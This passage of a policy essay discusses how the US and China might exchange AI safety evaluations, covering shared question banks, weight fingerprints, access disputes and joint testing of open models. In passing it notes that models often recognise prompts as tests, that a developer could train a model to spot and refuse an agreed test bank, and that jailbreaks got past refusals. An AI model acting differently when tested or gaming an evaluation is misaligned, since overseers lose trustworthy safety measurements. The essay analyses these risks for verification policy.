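A more serious problem is that attackers do not choose their questions at random. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused almost all plain harmful requests but often gave useful answers once testers added a jailbreak. The 200 questions would measure only resistance to plain requests. Adding jailbreaks would make the test more realistic, but each government would then have to put its attack methods into a question bank that the other could read.

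The model must also behave in the test as it would in use, but newer models often identify prompts as likely tests. Between rivals, a developer could also cheat deliberately by training its model to recognise the agreed bank and refuse everything in it. The fingerprint would not expose this, because the released model would be the same one the visitors had tested.

The two sides would learn the same thing from the test itself, but the American side could find out much more afterwards.

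| Question | What the US could establish about the Chinese open-weight model | What China could establish about the American closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often does it fail on requests like those in the bank? | No more than about 1.5% of the time | No more than about 1.5% of the time |
| Did the company release the tested weights? | Yes or no, by hashing the published files | Only if it trusts the chips in American data centres |
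| Do jailbreaks work? | Its own testers can try them after release | Only if its testers can get an account |
| What can the model do without safeguards? | Its own testers can remove them after release | Nothing from this exchange |
| Has the company kept a more dangerous model for itself? | Nothing from this exchange | Nothing from this exchange |

Very little information would leak. Each model's total is a number between 0 and 200, which holds less than eight bits, and the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights. Because so little is revealed, neither government would learn enough to be reassured about the other's models.

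The exchange could still be useful as a rehearsal. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment gave both sides confidence in the methods, which mattered more than the measurements themselves and helped later progress on arms control. A first AI exchange could use an old model with no commercial value to test the machine, the grading rule and the fingerprint before anything important depended on them.

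### How much access to allow

The strictest position is to keep China's testers out. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted in May that China could be a trustworthy partner and told Semafor that even a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Senator Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to talks but wanted details, and Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks, so the senators did not split along party lines.

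The fear of theft is a good reason to refuse a long, open-ended test of an unreleased hacking model, but not to refuse every exchange, because comparing published test methods reveals almost nothing worth stealing. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter technology controls on China, sees no conflict between those controls and cooperation on AI safety.

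Other proposals would let outsiders test both American and Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back* calls for authorised auditors to examine models before release for cyber risks, bioweapons and loss of human control, using the standards of a neutral technical body. Chinese open-weight models would need a certificate as well. The United States could enforce this by banning cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face from hosting uncertified foreign open models.

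This would partly solve the bargaining problem, because Chinese companies want their models on those sites and would have a reason to submit them early. But the United States could not stop a Chinese site from hosting the files, and a criminal would not care about the certificate. The neutral body would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which UK AISI declined to do when it refused to certify models as safe.

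A more cautious group wants the two countries to begin with methods. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts meet regularly to discuss how to test models and reduce their risks, with no bargaining and no access to American models. Each side would adopt whatever it found useful for its own reasons. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the dialogue also produce joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, suggested starting with shared worries about losing control of AI models, and expected no treaty. Gilad Abiri, in the Chinese-language Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before release.

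Work on test methods and open models is the most promising place to start, because most of the obstacles hardly apply. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each download the same model, such as GLM-5.3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, run an agreed public test and compare scores and transcripts. Neither would need a licence, a secure chip or a company's consent to run the model. The British, American and Singaporean institutes, whose network did not include China, did much the same with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and found errors that none of them had noticed alone.

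Even this would involve some risk. In that exercise, the American institute put extra work into one of its prompts and got a higher score than the British institute. A Chinese partner that read the transcripts would learn how the Americans did it and might use the technique to improve its own models. The two governments could limit this risk by agreeing on a simple prompt in advance, but the test would then underestimate what the model can do. Neither government would learn anything directly about the unreleased models that worry them most.
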